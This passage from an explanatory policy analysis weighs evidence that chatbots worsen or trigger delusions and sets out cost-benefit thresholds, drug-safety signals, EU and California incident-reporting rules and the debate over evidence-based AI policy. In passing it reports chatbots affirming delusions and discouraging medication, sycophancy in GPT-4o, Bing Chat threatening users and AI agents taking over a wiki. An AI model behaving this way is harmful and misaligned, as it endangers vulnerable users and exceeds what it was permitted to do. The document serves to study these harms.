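The claim about existing delusions has the best support, partly because a chatbot could worsen them either by strengthening the belief or by talking the person out of treatment. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old in a first episode of psychosis who confided in a chatbot. It agreed with his fears about medication and encouraged him not to take it. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, but they also worked on his chatbot use and his contact with other people, so it isn't clear which change helped. Still, stopping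 antipsychotics is a well-known cause of relapse, so the only doubtful step is whether the chatbot influenced his decision.

A reasonable reader could call this claim almost certain, because a single case would make it true and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A more sceptical reader might call it only "likely", because psychosis often gets worse without encouragement and clinicians who have read about chatbots may be too ready to blame them.

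The evidence on new delusions conflicts. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of 28 cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, raters suspected a first mental illness in 45% of reports and a worsening of an earlier one in 11%. Neither sample is typical. The first, from a hospital study, included only mental health patients, and the second consisted of survey reports that a support group collected from people who believed a chatbot had done harm.

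The survey's 45% is probably too high. Raters' agreement on whether an illness was new was only 0.35. About half the reports came from relatives, friends or partners, and their form had no question about earlier diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand reports but 9% of second-hand ones. Many illnesses that looked new may therefore not have been.

Someone who gives more weight to the Danish man with the diary, who slept normally and took no drugs, could reasonably call new delusions very likely. Someone else could put the chance at roughly even, because a person close to developing a delusion might have found another trigger within the year, such as an online forum. Tong and colleagues also note that some reported cases may involve strongly held odd ideas that fall short of psychosis.

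Evidence that chatbots harm some users isn't enough to show that they raise the overall rate of delusions, because they may also persuade other people to get help early. The Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 61%, near the bottom of the "likely" band. A reader who started at 20% instead of 30%, perhaps because earlier technologies had no known effect on the rate of delusions, would reach 47%, a "roughly even chance". One who started at 40% would reach 71%.

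The timing of the survey reports adds little support for a higher figure. Among the 86 with a known date, harm most often began between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But the cluster could also reflect growing chatbot use and the fact that the support group began collecting reports that August, when people were most likely to describe recent events. The timing would deserve more weight if hospital admissions for new psychosis had risen in the same months and then fallen after OpenAI withdrew the update.

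"Likely" also refers to an increase of any size. It covers an extra 30 cases per million users, as in the Wren example, as well as a doubling of the rate. An increase large enough to matter is less likely, and how much less depends on the threshold the reader chooses.

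## How much evidence is enough to act

A regulator who accepts that prolonged chatbot use probably raises the rate of delusions still has to decide what to do about it. That decision depends on how likely the harm is, what a measure would cost, and how much of the harm it would prevent. It can be sensible to act on a claim that is probably false, as people do when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. A regulator may also reasonably tolerate a harm that is almost certainly real if it is smaller than the cost of preventing it.

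### When a measure is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a model causes a harm, *L* the loss that a measure would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the measure, which people pay whether or not the model is harmful. On average the measure prevents a loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / *L*

The cost and the loss have to be in the same unit, so somebody must decide how bad a delusion is compared with, say, an interrupted conversation. Suppose a regulator values preventing one delusion at $100,000, which covers treatment, lost work and distress. Suppose also that Wren, which has a million users, causes either 30 extra delusions a year or none.

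A reminder to take a break is cheap. If 100,000 users talk to Wren for long enough to see it, and each would pay 50 cents a year to avoid the interruptions, the reminder costs $50,000. If Wren causes the 30 delusions and the reminder prevents three of them, it prevents a loss of $300,000. The reminder is worth having if the probability that Wren causes the delusions is above 50,000 / 300,000, or 17%. That can be true even if Wren is probably harmless.

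If Wren were withdrawn and its users did without a chatbot, all 30 delusions would be prevented, a harm valued at $3 million a year. But users would also lose its company, its help with work and the advice that led some of them to go to hospital when they were having a heart attack. If these benefits are worth $20 a year to each user, users would lose $20 million a year. That is more than the harm prevented, so the threshold is above 100%, and withdrawing Wren would be a mistake even if everyone knew that it caused 30 delusions a year.

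The table adds two measures. The first is switching to a safer model, which leads to 50 fewer delusions than Wren, as in the earlier comparison. Users like it slightly less, which costs them $1 each. The second is a limit of one hour a day, which costs the 100,000 heavy users $12 each.

| Measure | Cost | Delusions prevented if Wren is harmful | Loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | $50,000 | 3 | $300,000 | 17% |
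| Safer model | $1 million | 50 | $5 million | 20% |
| Limit of an hour a day | $1.2 million | 20 | $2 million | 60% |
| Withdrawal | $20 million | 30 | $3 million | Never worth it |

A regulator who asked only whether to ban Wren would miss the safer model, which prevents more delusions at a twentieth of the cost.

In practice the size of the harm is uncertain too, so the regulator should use the average of the possible sizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Wren causes no delusions, a 30% chance that it causes 30 and a 10% chance that it causes 300. The average is 39, and 30 of those come from the least likely outcome. A regulator who planned only for the most likely outcome would assume no delusions and do nothing.

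The rule also assumes that the decision can't be postponed. If results from a good study are due in six months and a measure is hard to reverse, waiting may be better, although some people may be harmed in the meantime. The company has little reason to delay adding a reminder, because it can remove the reminder in a day.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE panels usually make only conditional recommendations when certainty is low. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, includes Guyatt's table of five situations where a strong recommendation may still be right. In each, the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. This resembles the cost-benefit rule, since regret is small when the burden of a mistaken measure is small compared with the loss it might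 have prevented.

| Situation | Medical example |
|---|---|
| A treatment might save people from a life-threatening illness | Give oseltamivir for avian flu, based on evidence from seasonal flu |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Don't give azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Clear a bacterial infection before trying radiotherapy for an early lymphoma |
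| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | Avoid certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| An option might do very serious harm | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer |

The blood-thinner example is the closest to a company's choice between two chatbots. If good evidence showed that a flattering chatbot and a blunter one were equally useful, weak evidence that the flattering one worsens delusions could justify a strong recommendation against it. But the company would need good evidence that the two are equally useful, and the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o evidently didn't think its replacement was as good.

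The testosterone example could support advising people who have had psychosis to avoid hours of conversation with a chatbot. But this situation is the easiest to abuse, because people can imagine a very serious harm from almost any product. A panel that relies on it should explain how the harm would happen and estimate how likely it is.

### How drug regulators respond to a signal

Drug regulators often act before anyone has shown that a drug causes a harm. They start from a safety signal, which is information that suggests a possible new link and is strong enough to deserve investigation. Many signals come from reports by doctors and patients. Since nobody knows how many people took the drug without reporting anything, reviewers compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

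PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

*a* is the number of the drug's reports that mention the reaction, *b* is the number that don't, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of a drug's 400 reports mention psychosis, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports for other drugs, the ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. One widely used screen requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a statistical test result that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. A pass is only a reason to investigate further, because news coverage can also produce a burst of reports.

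As the evidence grows, regulators can demand data from the manufacturer, alert doctors, change the label, restrict the drug or suspend it. US rules require a warning about a serious hazard once there is reasonable evidence of a causal association, even if nobody has proved that the drug causes it. Clinicians appear to have no equivalent database for reporting harm from all chatbots in a common format, so reviewers can't calculate this ratio for ChatGPT and delusions.

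Early action worked well for aspirin and Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that damages the brain and liver of children recovering from flu or chickenpox. From 1980, small US studies found that children with the syndrome were more likely to have taken aspirin than similar children without it. The studies weren't randomised, and aspirin manufacturers argued that the evidence was too weak. The Surgeon General warned parents in 1982 anyway, and better studies later supported the link. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but even a mistaken warning would have done little harm, because parents could use paracetamol instead. The government did not require a warning label until 1986, after manufacturers had pressed for more research.

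Acting early was a mistake with Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug from the case on the doubled-risk rule. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects, although an FDA advisory panel had found no demonstrated link. Later research found no increase in birth defects among exposed babies. Birth defects did not fall after the withdrawal, but more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until the same combination of ingredients returned to the US market in 2013, so withdrawing Bendectin needed much better evidence than warning parents about aspirin.

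### What current laws require

Reporting an incident costs much less than withdrawing a product, so a law can reasonably require it on weaker evidence. Four sets of rules in the EU and California show how far lawmakers have applied this principle.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report any incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). They must report once they have established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Act does not give a percentage for "reasonable likelihood". A case that drug-safety reviewers would rate "probable" should qualify, and one they would rate "possible"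 might.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. It is debatable whether affirming a delusion is "unexpected" when the maker knows that the model flatters users.

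The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Garrigues. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT usually isn't a high-risk system anyway.

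Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The deadlines listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cover serious harm to mental health, so a company may have to file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused a user to be hospitalized with delusions.

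Two California laws have been in force since January 2026. SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. That definition could include ChatGPT. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Evidence of cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | An established link or its reasonable likelihood; for a death, suspicion | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread rights breach |
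| EU code for general-purpose models | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Reasonable suspicion | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts (refer them to a crisis service), or a known minor keeps chatting (remind them to take a break) | None | At least every three hours for the reminder |
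| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | The harm must have resulted from the incident; deception needs no injury | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Of these four, only the EU code is likely to require a company to report an adult user's delusion. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so separate delusions in thousands of users wouldn't qualify. SB 243 requires break reminders only for minors. It does so without any evidence that long conversations cause harm, which is defensible because reminders are so easy to provide.

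A company might avoid reporting an incident for fear of seeming to admit fault. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU code addresses this by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had reported that its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki, but Hennis doubts the event was serious enough to require a report. The code also tells companies to consider near misses when they reassess their risks. A dangerous reply that a user laughed off might count as one.

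Outsiders still don't know how many incidents there have been. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many had happened and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that governments should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting highly committal AI policy. They reason that scientists understand the risks of AI poorly, and that major laws passed without a clear understanding of them may do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with existing technology such as search engines. For Wren, the marginal risk compared with a search engine was zero.

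Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will neglect some harms. Companies choose what to disclose, many academics have taken industry money, and some harms are hard to measure. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Waiting may not produce more evidence if the companies that hold it have no reason to release it.

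Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can justify delaying substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

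Bommasani and colleagues have a good answer, because their high standard applies only to highly committal policy. They also call for more transparency and for reports of harm after release, and suggest that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the essay gives regulators no particular role in these steps. They add that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The essay later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

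The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The burden a measure imposes is a better guide to how much evidence it needs than whether the measure is substantive or procedural. A substantive rule that chatbots must not endorse delusions may impose little burden, while a procedural rule that companies must monitor users' mental health could greatly reduce users' privacy. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is fair for registration but not for every procedural rule.

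The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The dilemma is real for disruptive measures that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a model that people depend on, but much milder for measures that cause little disruption or that produce evidence themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports a measure of this milder kind, a reporting system through which leading AI developers would supply evidence.

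People also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. On that view, tests with simulated deluded users can help justify a small change to a chatbot's replies. They can't justify a ban, because they don't show how many delusions a ban would prevent. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, puts more weight on agreement among experts and suggests NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should organise it. Bommasani acknowledges concerns about the conference's ties to industry but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage them.

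### Setting thresholds before the evidence arrives

People who grade weak evidence have a lot of freedom. In the Bayesian calculation for real chatbots, changing one debatable likelihood ratio moved the probability that prolonged use raises the rate of delusions from 48% to 79%. Suppose the safety team at Wren's maker has similar evidence and is considering the one-hour daily limit, which has a threshold of 60%. Even an honest grader may be influenced by the conclusion they want. One who knows that managers dislike the limit may find the lower ratio more convincing, and one who favours the limit may prefer the higher.

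The team can guard against this by setting its thresholds before it sees the evidence, so that nobody can later raise a threshold from 60% to 80% because the answer came out at 70%. It should write down the exact question, the measures it is considering, the benefits and drawbacks of each, and the resulting thresholds. It should also set a date for the decision and name graders who have no stake in the outcome and, ideally, don't know the thresholds.

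Thresholds also show which disagreements affect the decision. Both 48% and 79% are above the thresholds for the break reminder and the safer model, so the team can adopt those without settling which estimate is right. They need to settle it only for the daily limit, because its threshold lies between the two estimates.

Some thresholds can be events instead of probabilities. The team could commit to a review within two weeks if clinicians report three patients who became deluded again when they returned to Wren, despite sleeping normally and taking no drugs. It could also commit to dropping the break reminder if a randomised test finds that people talk for just as long with it. Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar blueprint for governments that matches possible conditions, such as a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a harm is may still agree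 on what to do if particular evidence appears.

A threshold set in advance can turn out to be wrong, and no team will foresee every kind of evidence it might get, such as a leaked memo. The team should be able to change a threshold, as long as it records the old value, the new one and the reason. Motivated reasoning can also distort the thresholds. A company that counts its lost revenue as a cost but leaves out its users' suffering can make almost any measure look too expensive. People outside the company, including clinicians and people who have had delusions, should help decide how much weight to give a delusion. Before grading starts, the company should give the thresholds to a regulator or an outside evaluator, which can then check whether the company kept to them.
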